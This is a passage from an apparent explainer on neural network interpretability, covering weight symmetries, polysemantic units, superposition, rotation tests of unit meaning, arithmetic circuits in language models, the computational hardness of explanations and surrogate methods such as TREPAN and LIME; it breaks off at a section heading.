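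A ReLU between the two steps would block this by turning u2 from −1 into zero, which would make the patient's score 10 instead of 9. Because an activation function works on each unit separately, it matters how a layer divides its information among the units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes such a layer as having a "privileged basis", meaning that something in the architecture makes the individual units special. Its main example of a layer without one is a word embedding, the list of numbers that represents a word inside a language model. Applying a random M to the embedding and M⁻¹ to the weights that follow would produce a model that behaves identically, even though every number in the list would be different.

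Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, contain both kinds of layer. Each block has an MLP (multilayer perceptron), an ordinary hidden layer with an activation function, and a set of attention heads, which move information from one word to another. A head calculates how much one word should draw on another by multiplying the first word by a "query" matrix and the second by a "key" matrix, then multiplying the two results together. In the standard design, only the product of the two matrices affects the outcome. Zhao and colleagues show that M and its inverse can therefore be inserted between them without changing the result, and that another such pair can be inserted between the two matrices that determine what the head passes on. A single number in a query matrix has no meaning of its own, because it could be almost any other number in a model that behaves identically.

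Symmetries can't fully explain why single weights seldom mean anything. In the early 1990s, mathematicians proved that, under certain conditions, some tanh networks that compute the same function can differ only in the order and signs of their units. The function then nearly determines the weights, but a person may still be unable to say what any of them stands for. ReLU networks that compute the same function can differ in more ways. For example, ReLU(0 × x + 0) and ReLU(0 × x − 1) are both zero for every x, but no rescaling turns one into the other.

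### Concepts spread over many units

Smolensky proposed that a concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and that each unit takes part in many such patterns. He rejected the idea that each unit stands for a concept, as a word does. His example was a network that turns English verbs into their past tense. It represents "go" as a large pattern over very fine-grained properties of sound, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". People had designed those units, so each still had a meaning, at least to a phonetician, but nobody designs hidden units when training sets them.

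Researchers call this arrangement a distributed representation. Smolensky proposed it as a hypothesis about human intuition and said he was formulating it, not arguing for it. Later researchers found much inside trained networks that fits it.

Many units respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in the image classifier ResNet50. Unit 1929 in the network's second-to-last layer is highly active for pictures of lipstick and of wild boars. Unit 1506 responds to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. Clock faces and combination locks both have round dials, but it is harder to see what the birds have in common with them.

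Language models have such units too. Geva and colleagues found in 2020 that units in a small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average, according to the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. *NeuronScope* (2026) sorted the descriptions of what activates one unit in Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B and got several well-separated clusters. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even units that are unusually informative about one concept also respond to others. It also reports that such a unit tends to have a different range of activations for each concept, with little overlap, so someone who knows how active the unit is may be able to tell which concept set it off.

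In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) started from concepts instead of units. They broke down the MLP activations of language models into features, each combining a small group of units that are active together. Related features share some of these groups. This is close to Smolensky's picture, except that their typical pattern involves only a few of a layer's units.

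This evidence concerns activations, but it also affects weights, because a weight connects one unit to another and is only as easy to interpret as those units. Suppose a positive weight leads from the lipstick-and-boar unit to the output "wild boar". It raises the boar score for every picture of a lipstick as well as for pictures of boars, and other weights in the layer have to make up for that. Anyone who predicted the effect of changing this weight from boars alone would be wrong about lipsticks.

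The mixing that M produces is enough to make units polysemantic. In the hospital example, u1 responds to both fever and a fast pulse. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* explains polysemanticity in general as a result of describing the same point in different coordinates. If this were the only cause, a layer would have at least as many units as features, and a researcher who found the right M⁻¹ could give each feature its own unit. Elhage and colleagues proposed that a layer can represent more features than it has units, which no change of coordinates could undo.

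### Five features in two units

Their hypothesis is that networks store more features than they have units, by giving the features overlapping directions. They call this superposition. To see whether it could happen at all, they trained very small networks on artificial data. One of these networks receives five features, has to squeeze them into two units, and then has to recover all five from the two activations. In symbols, its output is

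x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where x is the list of five features, W is the matrix of ten weights that turns them into two activations, and b is a list of constants. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, so the same ten weights put the features in and read them out.

The network stored more features when each was present less often. When all five were always present, it stored the two most important as directions at right angles to each other and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

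In the pentagon, the activations of the two units are the coordinates of a point on a flat sheet. Each feature is an arrow of length 1 from the center, and the arrows for features A, B, C, D and E are 72 degrees apart, in that order. To read a feature, the network measures how far the point lies in the direction of that feature's arrow, subtracts a constant and applies ReLU. If only A is present, the point lies at the tip of A's arrow. The measurement is then 1 for A, 0.309 for its neighbors B and E (the cosine of 72 degrees), and −0.809 for C and D (the cosine of 144 degrees). Subtracting 0.31 brings the neighbors just below zero, and ReLU then sets them to zero.

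| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | A reads | B reads | C reads | D reads | E reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.59 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.31 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a single feature is present, it reads 0.69 instead of 1, but the other four correctly read zero. The scheme also works when two neighbors are present. It fails when A and C, which are 144 degrees apart, are both present. Both then read zero, and B, which lies between them, reads 0.31 although it is absent.

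A better way of reading the units wouldn't fix this, because the information needed to tell some combinations of features apart is lost. The arrows for A and C add up to an arrow that points exactly in B's direction and is 0.62 times as long. In the experiment, a feature that was present could have any strength between 0 and 1, so A and C at full strength produce the same two activations as B at strength 0.62.

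That is why the features must rarely be present together. Half of the ten possible pairs are 144 degrees apart. If each feature is present half the time, independently of the others, 81% of inputs contain two or more features, and the network would make mistakes constantly. If each is present one time in ten, the share falls to 8%, and if one time in a hundred, to about 0.1%. The network can then store five features and make only occasional errors. If it stored only two, it would get the other three wrong whenever they appeared.

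The ReLU is just as necessary. Without it and the constant, A alone would produce readings of 1 for itself, 0.31 for two other features and −0.81 for the remaining two, and those errors would remain on every input. Elhage and colleagues note that a purely linear network never benefits from storing more features than it has units. With a ReLU, interference that pushes a reading below zero causes no error as long as only one feature is present, and a negative constant can also cancel small positive interference.

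The ten weights of the pentagon are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31 for the first unit, and 0, 0.95, 0.59, −0.59 and −0.95 for the second. The first unit responds to all five features and the second to four of them. Nobody could interpret the 0.59 without the other nine weights, and even those are partly arbitrary. The outputs depend only on the angles between the arrows, so turning the whole pentagon by 10 degrees would change every weight without changing any output.

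A layer of n units has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, so larger layers have room for far more features. This scheme probably suits language, because most features of a text are rare. Few words in any text refer to Martin Luther King, to use the paper's example.

Still, the experiment shows only that superposition can happen. Elhage and colleagues generated the data themselves, built in the assumption that features are rare, and said it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". We would expect polysemantic units from superposition, but also from ordinary mixing. Gurnee and colleagues provided better evidence in 2023. According to the Alignment Forum post, they found that small combinations of polysemantic units in language models could pick out concepts cleanly. *Understanding AI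 from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says that researchers have increasingly moved from studying single units to studying features.

### Rotating the units

If features can lie in any direction, a single unit in a layer may be no more meaningful than a random mixture of units. Researchers have tested this since the early years of modern deep learning, and their results at first seemed to conflict.

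Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared single units with random directions, which are randomly weighted sums of all the units in a layer. They used AlexNet, an early and influential image classifier, and a network that reads handwritten digits. For each unit and each random direction, they picked out the images that activated it most, from a set not used in training. The images for one unit might share a rounded lower stroke, for example, but the images for a random direction looked just as much alike. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that meaning lies in the whole space of activations, not in the individual units.

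Szegedy and colleagues compared the images by eye, and only those at the top of each ranking. People are good at finding something in common among ten pictures, so the test was not hard for a random direction to pass. The team acknowledged that the test left the network's behavior on other images unexplained.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) measured what each unit responds to instead of judging it by eye. They assembled a large collection of images in which people had marked objects, parts, materials, textures and colors, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, a program found the image regions where the unit was most active (the top 0.5%) and calculated how much they overlapped with the regions people had marked as, say, "lamp". A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the overlap was more than 4% of the two areas combined.

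Researchers rotated the 256 units of the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize places. A rotation replaces the units with 256 mixtures of them while preserving all the distances between activation patterns, as turning a map preserves the distances between towns. The rotated units detected 80% fewer different concepts than the original units, though they should have detected about as many if the original units were nothing special. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. The rotated layer still contained exactly the same information, because the next layer could reverse the rotation first, so the network's outputs could remain the same even though most of its readable units had disappeared.

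A 4% overlap is a lenient threshold, though Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds did not change the ranking of networks. They also asked people to check the labels. For 194 of the 256 units, raters accepted descriptions that other people had written earlier. For those 194 units, they accepted 71% of the program's labels, while a second set of raters accepted 91% of the human ones. A follow-up paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), repeated the full rotation on two more versions of AlexNet and again found far fewer readable units.

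The two results are compatible because the images that most strongly activate a random direction can look alike without matching any concept on a list. The count is the stricter measure. Both results concern small image classifiers that predate large language models, but they shaped later work.

Some of that work tested whether separately trained networks learn the same units. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared image classifiers that had the same architecture but different random starting weights, and found that they matched more closely unit by unit than after a rotation. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) also found that the choice of units matters, but that a network doesn't need a particular set to reach the same accuracy.

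The activation function seems to be an important reason why units are special. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested this with new activation functions that favor directions other than the units. After training, the activations clustered only around the new directions. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues mathematically that the task can also matter. If networks have no spare units and a task is hard enough to require most of their units, there is little room for different solutions, so separately trained networks are pushed toward the same units.

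*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test for language models. It applied the rotation test to 12 models from six families, looking at the residual stream, the running total to which each part of a transformer adds its results. Elhage and colleagues had listed the residual stream among the places where units should not be special, because no activation function acts on it unit by unit.

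The test matches each unit in one model with the unit in another whose activations rise and fall with it most closely over a set of sentences, then measures the correlation between the two on different sentences. A second run does the same after rotating one of the models. Rotation lowered the average correlation only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.25, but the drop occurred in all 12 model pairs tested. Units also matched linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or a word is pleasant, slightly better before rotation than after. For every model and every kind of comparison, however, a computer search found some other rotation that did better than the model's own units, usually by a wide margin.

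de Varda and colleagues call the units "partially canonical", which is a fair description, though the evidence is more bad news than good for anyone who hopes to read a language model one unit at a time. Most of the effect comes from training. In five sizes of a model called Pythia, the advantage of the original units over rotated ones was close to zero at the random start and grew to about 0.014 on average. One suspect is Adam, a common learning algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so treats the individual units as special even where the architecture doesn't. In networks for vision and hearing, the same test had shown units much closer to the best possible rotation. Language may require a network to reuse the same units for more purposes, but de Varda and colleagues leave that question open.

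Single numbers are more likely to mean something inside the MLPs, where an activation function does act on each unit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the units in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "the parents are". They ranked units by their estimated influence on the choice of verb, kept the top ones, and fixed all the others at their average activation. About 200 MLP units were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. When they used the MLP's outputs, which come one linear step later, they needed about 100 times as many. The argument about M predicts this difference, because the activation function makes the individual units special and the next linear step mixes them again.

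The set of 200 units was also about as small as the sets of features that specially trained tools extract. This corrects the view that single units are useless for understanding language models. But the sentences followed four simple templates, and a unit that matters for verb agreement may do something unrelated in other texts. de Varda and colleagues make a similar point about their own results. A unit can carry more information than a random direction and still respond to several different things.

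Even where a unit is worth studying, its weights are easier to interpret together than separately. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) splits the weights of single MLP units into several directions, each linked to its own group of words. Removing one direction could switch off one of a unit's roles. Each direction is a pattern across the unit's whole list of weights, so no single number carries any of the meanings by itself.

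## Why a model's reasons can be hard to extract

The 500-tree forest's rationale is opaque even though each of its parameters is readable. Size is the obvious cause, but a small model's rationale can also be hard to extract, and sometimes even a computer can't find it in reasonable time.

### Too many things count at once

A linear spam filter might have one weight for each of 20,000 words. It adds up the weights of the different words in an email and labels the email spam if the total is above zero. Every weight passes the parameter test. If "winner" has a weight of 0.9, deleting that word lowers the total by 0.9, whatever else the email contains.

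Suppose a spam filter scores an email by adding the weights of its 200 different words. The five largest weights belong to "free" (1.2), "winner" (0.9), "click" (0.8), "offer" (0.6) and "prize" (0.5), which add up to 4 points. Someone who looked only at these five words would predict spam. But if the other 195 words have an average weight of −0.03, they lower the total by 5.85 points to −1.85, and the filter classifies the email as not spam. Each of the 195 words has little effect by itself, but leaving them all out gives the wrong answer. A complete explanation therefore has to list all 200 weights, most of which won't help explain how the filter classifies the next email.

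Lipton described this problem in *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, an essay for the data science website KDnuggets, which he later developed into his paper. He imagined a model that diagnoses diabetes and outputs the patient's sugar intake and body mass as the reasons. That explanation might be enough for a model with a few input variables. But if a model has a million variables and each supplies a little of the evidence, naming a few prominent ones might not describe the model's behavior faithfully. He added that a variable with a large weight may explain few decisions if it has the same value 95% of the time.

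In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, the philosopher John Zerilli calls a model "intelligible" if a person can inspect it part by part, and "fathomable" if they can take it in all at once. A simple linear model is both. Very large linear models, long lists of rules and random forests are intelligible but not fathomable, and so is the spam filter. Zerilli considers deep neural networks neither, though he grants that they are "tractable", meaning that a computer can carry out each of their operations exactly.

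He attributes the obscurity of large linear models to the limits of human attention and memory, but thinks neural networks are opaque in a deeper way, almost in principle, because it is practically impossible to disentangle the effects of so many interacting inputs. That is still a practical limit, though a more severe one. He also says that linearity keeps a model intelligible, but random forests, which he counts as intelligible, aren't linear. A person can understand each part of the forest or the spam filter without looking at the other parts. The spam filter is easier still to understand because a word has the same effect in every email.

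### Inputs that interact

Two inputs interact if the effect of one depends on the value of the other. In the two-switch network, turning on the first switch raises the output if the second is off and lowers it if the second is on.

A model's reasons become harder to follow when it has more switches. Suppose a model has ten switches and outputs 1 if an odd number are on, and 0 otherwise. Turning on the third switch raises the output in half the cases and lowers it in the other half, so its average effect is zero, even though flipping it always changes the output. A person who knows the positions of only nine switches can only guess the output.

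A decision tree for this rule has to check all ten switches on every route. If a route ended after nine checks, two settings that differ only in the tenth switch would get the same output, which would be wrong for one of them. Ten yes-or-no checks make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 routes, so the tree has 1,024 leaves (the endpoints where it gives its output). Each check is as simple as whether switch 7 is on, but a person who tried to summarize the tree route by route would fail, even though "an odd number of switches is on" is a complete rationale.

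How hard the rule is to state therefore depends on the vocabulary:

| Form of description | Size |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1,023 questions |
| List of all settings with output 1 | 512 settings |
| Tree whose branches may rejoin | 19 questions |
| Network built like the two-switch one | 10 hidden units |
| English | One phrase |

The third form is so much smaller than the first because it only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even. That takes one question about the first switch and two about each of the other nine. The network's hidden units are ReLU(count), ReLU(count − 1) and so on up to ReLU(count − 9), and the weights in the last line are 1, −2, 2, −2 and so on.

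English can describe this tree briefly only because it has the word "odd". Someone who didn't know the concept might study the tree for weeks and conclude that it had no rationale. People who fail to find a short description of a trained model may also be missing a concept.

Even so, no vocabulary could give every rule a short description. A rule assigns an output of 0 or 1 to each of the 1,024 settings of the switches, so there are 2^1,024 possible rules, or about 10^308. With 30 letters and punctuation marks, there are only about 3 × 10^295 different texts of up to 200 characters. Each text can describe at most one rule in any given language, so fewer than one rule in a trillion has a description that short.

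A trained model is more likely to have a short description than a rule picked at random from all possible rules, because the data it was trained on has regularities. But as Lipton observes in the KDnuggets essay, people sometimes turn to machine learning because simple rules were not good enough for their task.

### When there may be no single rule

Arithmetic is a good test of whether a network has learned a rule, because people already know rules that work. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied whether language models follow a general procedure, like the column subtraction children learn, or have memorized the answers. They examined four models (two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) as they completed prompts such as "226 − 68 =".

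The researchers mainly used activation patching, which replaces the activations of one part of the model with those from another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If the model's output shifts toward the other prompt's answer, that part matters. In the smaller Llama model, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt, where MLPs in the second half of the network produced the answer. To check this circuit, the researchers replaced the activations of everything outside it with averages. The model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the score it gave the correct answer.

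Within those MLPs, 200 units per layer, or about 1.5%, were enough to get the arithmetic right. Many of these units respond to patterns that a person can recognize. One is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of those results. Others respond to even numbers, certain digits or two equal numbers. A program matched 91% of the 3,200 most important units for each operation to at least one such pattern.

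None of these units computes 226 − 68, but together they can single out the answer. For example, one unit favors results from 150 to 180. Suppose that another favors results that end in 8, and a third favors results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 fits all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" (rules of thumb) and consider it neither a general procedure nor plain memorization.

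They tested this by switching off all the units that matched a given pattern. Accuracy on prompts that fit the pattern fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and by less on other prompts. They attribute the remaining accuracy partly to the other heuristics, which still supported the right answer.

There is strong evidence that these units matter, but their labels are less certain. The researchers chose the categories by looking at the units, and counted a unit as a match if the overlap exceeded 60%. They acknowledge that people may be imposing their own concepts on the model.

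The account also explains right answers better than wrong ones, which are the more informative test. Prompts that the model got wrong matched more heuristics on average than those it got right, and the total support those heuristics gave the correct answer was only slightly lower. A person who knew all the heuristics would still have trouble predicting which sums the model would get wrong.

David Marr, an early theorist of vision and the brain, expected some phenomena to be like this. Zerilli quotes his description of them as the work of many simultaneous processes "whose interaction is its own simplest description". If language models' arithmetic were like this, nobody would ever find a short rationale for it, but later research suggests that one can be found, at least for addition.

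In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue that three models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, do have a procedure for addition. They say the models represent each number by its positions on several circles and a line. On one circle, numbers with the same last digit, such as 6 and 16, share a position. The models add two numbers by combining the numbers' angles, much as one adds hours on a clock.

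Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by running GPT-J on one sum and inserting activations for a number from another sum. The model's real activations raised the score of the other sum's answer by 8.34 points, and activations calculated from the circles and the line raised it by 7.21. This is good evidence that the model uses this representation. But they could not isolate the step that combines the angles, and they acknowledge that the clock may be only one of several methods the models use. Their description also worked less well for whole-number division and for multiplying by 1.5.

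Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, came closer to that step in Llama-3.1-8B. They found that 28 units in one MLP, about 0.2% of it, form clusters that each compute the sum on a different circle. Goodfire, the company where several of the researchers work, gives the example of 6 + 8 in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. One calculation shows that the sum is even, another that it leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, and another that it ends in 4.

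The model uses the same units for months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the intermediate result from month questions into ordinary sums, the model output the predicted number over 60% of the time, counting outputs that were exactly 100 too high. For month questions the model had answered wrongly, the copied result was the correct sum 63% of the time, so the mistake often came after the addition.

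Steering the model directly with the circles required signals ten times their natural strength, and Goodfire calls the explanation "compelling, but incomplete". But the clusters suggest that the mechanism is more organized than an unordered collection of rules of thumb. A unit that responds to sums ending in 4 looks like a rule of thumb when studied alone, but it can be one step in an orderly calculation. The two accounts may well describe the same kind of unit at different levels.

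Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) support the heuristics account in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* In three Llama models, they found a core set of units that the models use for equations, word problems and Python code. Sometimes a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another. Copying these units' activations from the successful attempt into the failed one corrected over 97% of such failures in addition and subtraction. However, the copied activations may contain the answer, so the result is better evidence of where the models do arithmetic than of how they do it.

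All these experiments used numbers small enough for the model to read and write each one as a single piece of text. Longer sums require carrying. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied this by having Alibaba's Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it needs each carry before it has written the digits to the right. The researchers propose that it makes a noisy, continuous estimate of what the columns to the right contribute, then rounds it down to a whole number.

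In a shorter sum, 132 + 245 + 322, the tens and the units each add up to 9, so the hundreds column receives 0.99 from the right and the correct carry is 0. If noise pushes the estimate to 1.01, the model carries 1 and begins its answer with 7 instead of 6. The errors that Wen and colleagues observed cluster near such thresholds. This description takes only a few sentences and, unlike the bag of heuristics, predicts which sums are risky. None of the later papers has a comparable account of multiplication or division, where the case for a collection of heuristics is still strongest.

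### Exact rules in unfamiliar terms

A model can also follow an exact rule that experts in its subject cannot understand. In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Ross Quinlan developed ID3, a program that builds decision trees from examples, and applied it to chess endgames, in which few pieces are left. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, described a tree that ID3 built from a complete set of positions. The tree was entirely correct and quick to use, but chess experts could not understand it.

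Chess experts may have struggled with Quinlan's ID3 endgame tree because of its size, and not necessarily because it used concepts foreign to them. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) attributes their difficulty to the tree's high complexity. Quinlan had also interviewed chess experts to find the properties of positions that his trees should test, so the individual tests needn't have been strange to them. The way the tree combined the tests may have been unfamiliar.

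Alen Shapiro, who wrote a thesis on the subject, also complained that computers had been producing rules "opaque to the user". His remedy was structured induction, in which an expert divides the problem into smaller ones and the program learns a rule for each. The resulting rules were understandable and correctly classified endgame positions that players of international master standard found difficult. So at least some hard endgames have rules that people can follow. But smaller rules are easier to read whether or not their concepts are familiar, so Shapiro's success doesn't show whether the main problem with the earlier rules was their size or their unfamiliar concepts.

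In 2018, the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the information scientist Solon Barocas distinguished inscrutable models from non-intuitive ones. A model is inscrutable if its rules are too numerous or too entangled for a person to follow. It is non-intuitive if people can follow its rules but can't see why those rules should hold. Suppose a lender's model refuses everyone who types their name in capital letters. Any applicant could predict its decisions perfectly and say what would change them, but she couldn't see why capital letters should have anything to do with repaying a loan. Inspecting the model would not tell her, because the answer depends on the people in the lender's data.

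Ordinary training can easily produce rules like this. The sign of a weight in the KDnuggets essay's diabetes model can depend on the other input variables, as with the weight linking vaccination to flu risk, so a harmful habit may get a negative weight. Unlike the chess tree, which the experts could not understand, such a diabetes model could be small enough to read and still be non-intuitive.

### Explanations that are hard to compute

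Extracting a model's reasons can be hard even for a program, although a computer can easily store 20,000 weights or 1,024 routes. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proved in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that the task is computationally hard for some models and some kinds of explanation.

They consider models whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no, and ask how the time needed to explain a decision grows with the size of the model. Their example is a journal that uses a model to reject papers. One explanation is the smallest change that would have gotten a paper accepted, such as adding a better motivation and deleting two formulas. Another is a sufficient reason, a set of facts that guarantees rejection regardless of the rest of the paper, such as having more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points. A third is what share of the papers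 with certain properties the model accepts.

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse the decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Do these facts guarantee the decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| How many inputs with these properties get a yes? | Easy | Hard | Hard |

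"Easy" means the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe no fast method exists. "Harder still" marks a problem that would probably stay hard even for a machine that could instantly solve the "hard" problems in the first two rows.

The smallest change is easy to find for the spam filter because each word's effect on the score doesn't depend on the other words. A program can list the possible changes, rank them by how much each would lower the score, and apply them from the top until the filter no longer classifies the email as spam. Each change either deletes a word with a positive weight or adds one with a negative weight.

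Barceló and colleagues show that networks of ReLU units can reproduce any logical formula. For inputs of 0 and 1, the unit ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) from the two-switch network outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". The unit ReLU(1 − x) computes "not". Finding out whether any input makes a network output 1 can therefore amount to solving an arbitrary logic puzzle. Trying every combination works for ten switches, but 300 switches have about 2 × 10^90 combinations, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

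These proofs support the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks, but they don't rank trees against linear models, since each is easier for one of the four questions. Counting is the hard question for linear models, though a program can quickly estimate the count to any desired accuracy. For networks, quick estimates of this kind are impossible under standard assumptions. Depth also seems to matter. For networks with weights of limited precision, the smallest change is harder to find with 36 layers than with six, again under an assumption that researchers believe but haven't proved.

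Computing time can't be the only measure of interpretability, because a program can find the smallest change to an email almost at once even though nobody can grasp the spam filter as a whole. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that computing time is the right measure, and their results describe the worst case. The networks people train in practice may be easier to explain. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) applies the same kind of analysis to ensembles, which combine many smaller models, as the forest does. A program can often avoid the worst case by producing an approximate explanation, or one that is right on most inputs, but then someone has to check how often the explanation is wrong.

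## Extracting reasons without reading the weights

Minsky's outside observer can test her hypotheses about a model by running it on inputs she chooses, without reading any weights. Several methods do this more or less systematically. None of them guarantees a correct explanation, so it matters how each one goes wrong and how a user would notice.

### Trying inputs

In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a robotics graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a neural network to drive a Humvee. According to Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, he would steer for a few minutes while a computer recorded a camera's view and his responses, then let the network take over. This went well until the Humvee came to a bridge and swerved to one side. Pomerleau grabbed the wheel just in time to avoid a crash.

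Back in the lab, Pomerleau tested how the network responded to many images. He eventually found that it had been using the grass along the roadside to tell which way the road went, so the look of the bridge confused it. This explanation is short, and it predicts trouble on other roads without grassy edges. He had found part of the network's rationale without deciphering its weights.

But he might never have thought to test for grass without the swerve at the bridge, and people who probe a model find only what they think to test. In 2014, Jeff Clune's team discovered that image classifiers could mistake wiggly lines for a starfish and black-and-yellow stripes for a school bus. The team needed a program to search for such images, because testing the classifiers on ordinary photographs would not have revealed these mistakes.

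Probing can also mislead when several inputs are each enough to produce the outcome. The hospital's decision tree classes a patient with a temperature of 39 degrees and a pulse of 130 as urgent. If a tester lowers only the temperature, to 37, the patient is still urgent because of the pulse, and if she lowers only the pulse, to 80, the fever has the same effect. Someone who changes one variable at a time would conclude that neither matters. Changing both exposes the mistake, but as variables are added there are soon too many combinations to test.

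A program can take over the search for changes that reverse a decision, producing a counterfactual explanation, for example that a bank would have granted a loan if the applicant's income had been above $15,000. *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models* (Moreira, Chou and colleagues, 2020) describes the simplest method, which changes the input at random until the output flips. The paper points out that such an explanation is always true of the model, because it reports an output the model gave. But the explanation applies to only one applicant, and the next may need a different change. A search that stops at its first success also misses other changes that would have worked.

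### Imitating the model

To describe more than one decision, a program can run the model on a large number of cases and fit a simpler model, the surrogate, to the outputs. Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published an early method of this kind, TREPAN, in 1996. It turns a trained network into a decision tree:

1. The program runs the network on the training cases and records the network's answers, whether or not they are correct.
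2. It finds the question that best separates the cases by the network's answers. A question can take the form "Do at least two of these three conditions hold?"
3. It goes to the branch where the tree and the network still disagree most often, invents realistic new cases that belong there, and runs the network on them too.
4. It adds another question at that branch, and continues until the tree reaches a size limit.

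An ordinary tree-learning program runs short of data after a few questions, because each question divides the remaining cases. TREPAN avoids this by generating artificial cases.

The small hospital network shows where such a tree has difficulty. The network classes a patient with a pulse of 90 as urgent above 38 degrees, but a patient with a pulse of 110 as urgent above 37. A tree that tests only whether the temperature is above 38 therefore misclassifies a patient at 37.5 degrees with a pulse of 110. Adding tests of the pulse would approximate the sliding threshold with a series of steps. Smaller steps match the network more closely but make the tree longer. A user who insists on a perfect match may get a tree as hard to understand as the 500-tree forest.

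LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations"), a widely cited method from 2016, explains one decision at a time rather than the whole model. As Moreira and colleagues describe it, LIME makes many random changes to the input, runs the model on each changed version, and fits a linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the versions closest to the original.

A sufficiently local linear model would be easy to find for the hospital patient at 39 degrees with a pulse of 100. Each extra degree adds 1 point to the network's score, and each extra heartbeat adds 0.05. For the patient at 35 degrees with a pulse of 70, each extra degree subtracts 2 points and the pulse makes no difference. Each explanation is correct for values close to its own patient's. A nurse who applied the first explanation to the second patient would expect warming to make the case more urgent, but it would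 make it less urgent.

LIME changes the input at random, so two runs can explain the same decision differently. Such a difference is a useful warning sign, as is an explanation that depends heavily on how far the changes stray from the original input. An extension called Anchor outputs if-then rules and indicates where they apply. Moreira and colleagues replace LIME's linear model with a Bayesian network, a diagram that also shows how the input variables depend on one another.

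### High fidelity, no explanation

Fidelity, the share of cases in which a surrogate gives the same output as the model, can be a badly misleading measure of how good the surrogate is. Suppose a lender's model refuses 400 of 10,000 applicants. A surrogate that approves everyone matches the model in the other 9,600 cases, so its fidelity is 96%, but it explains none of the refusals.

| Surrogate | Refusals it reproduces | Approvals it gets wrong | Fidelity |
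|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 0 of 400 | 0 of 9,600 | 96% |
| Refuse anyone who meets a certain condition | 300 of 400 | 300 of 9,600 | 96% |

The second surrogate has the same fidelity but is far more informative, even though the real model approved half of the 600 people the surrogate refuses. Reporting agreement separately for refusals and approvals would show the difference.

Even a surrogate that agrees with the model on every recorded case may rely on different features. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's outputs, found that the linear model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history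 are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate can use race to imitate a model that uses only those two features.

She says it is "entirely possible" that COMPAS doesn't depend on race beyond those correlations, but this doesn't show that it's true. Someone with access could check whether race is among its inputs and whether changing race alone changes the prediction. More agreement on existing cases can't settle this, because the variables are correlated in those cases. The test needs cases where one variable changes without the other, as at Pomerleau's bridge, where the road continued without grass beside it.

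### Giving each input a score

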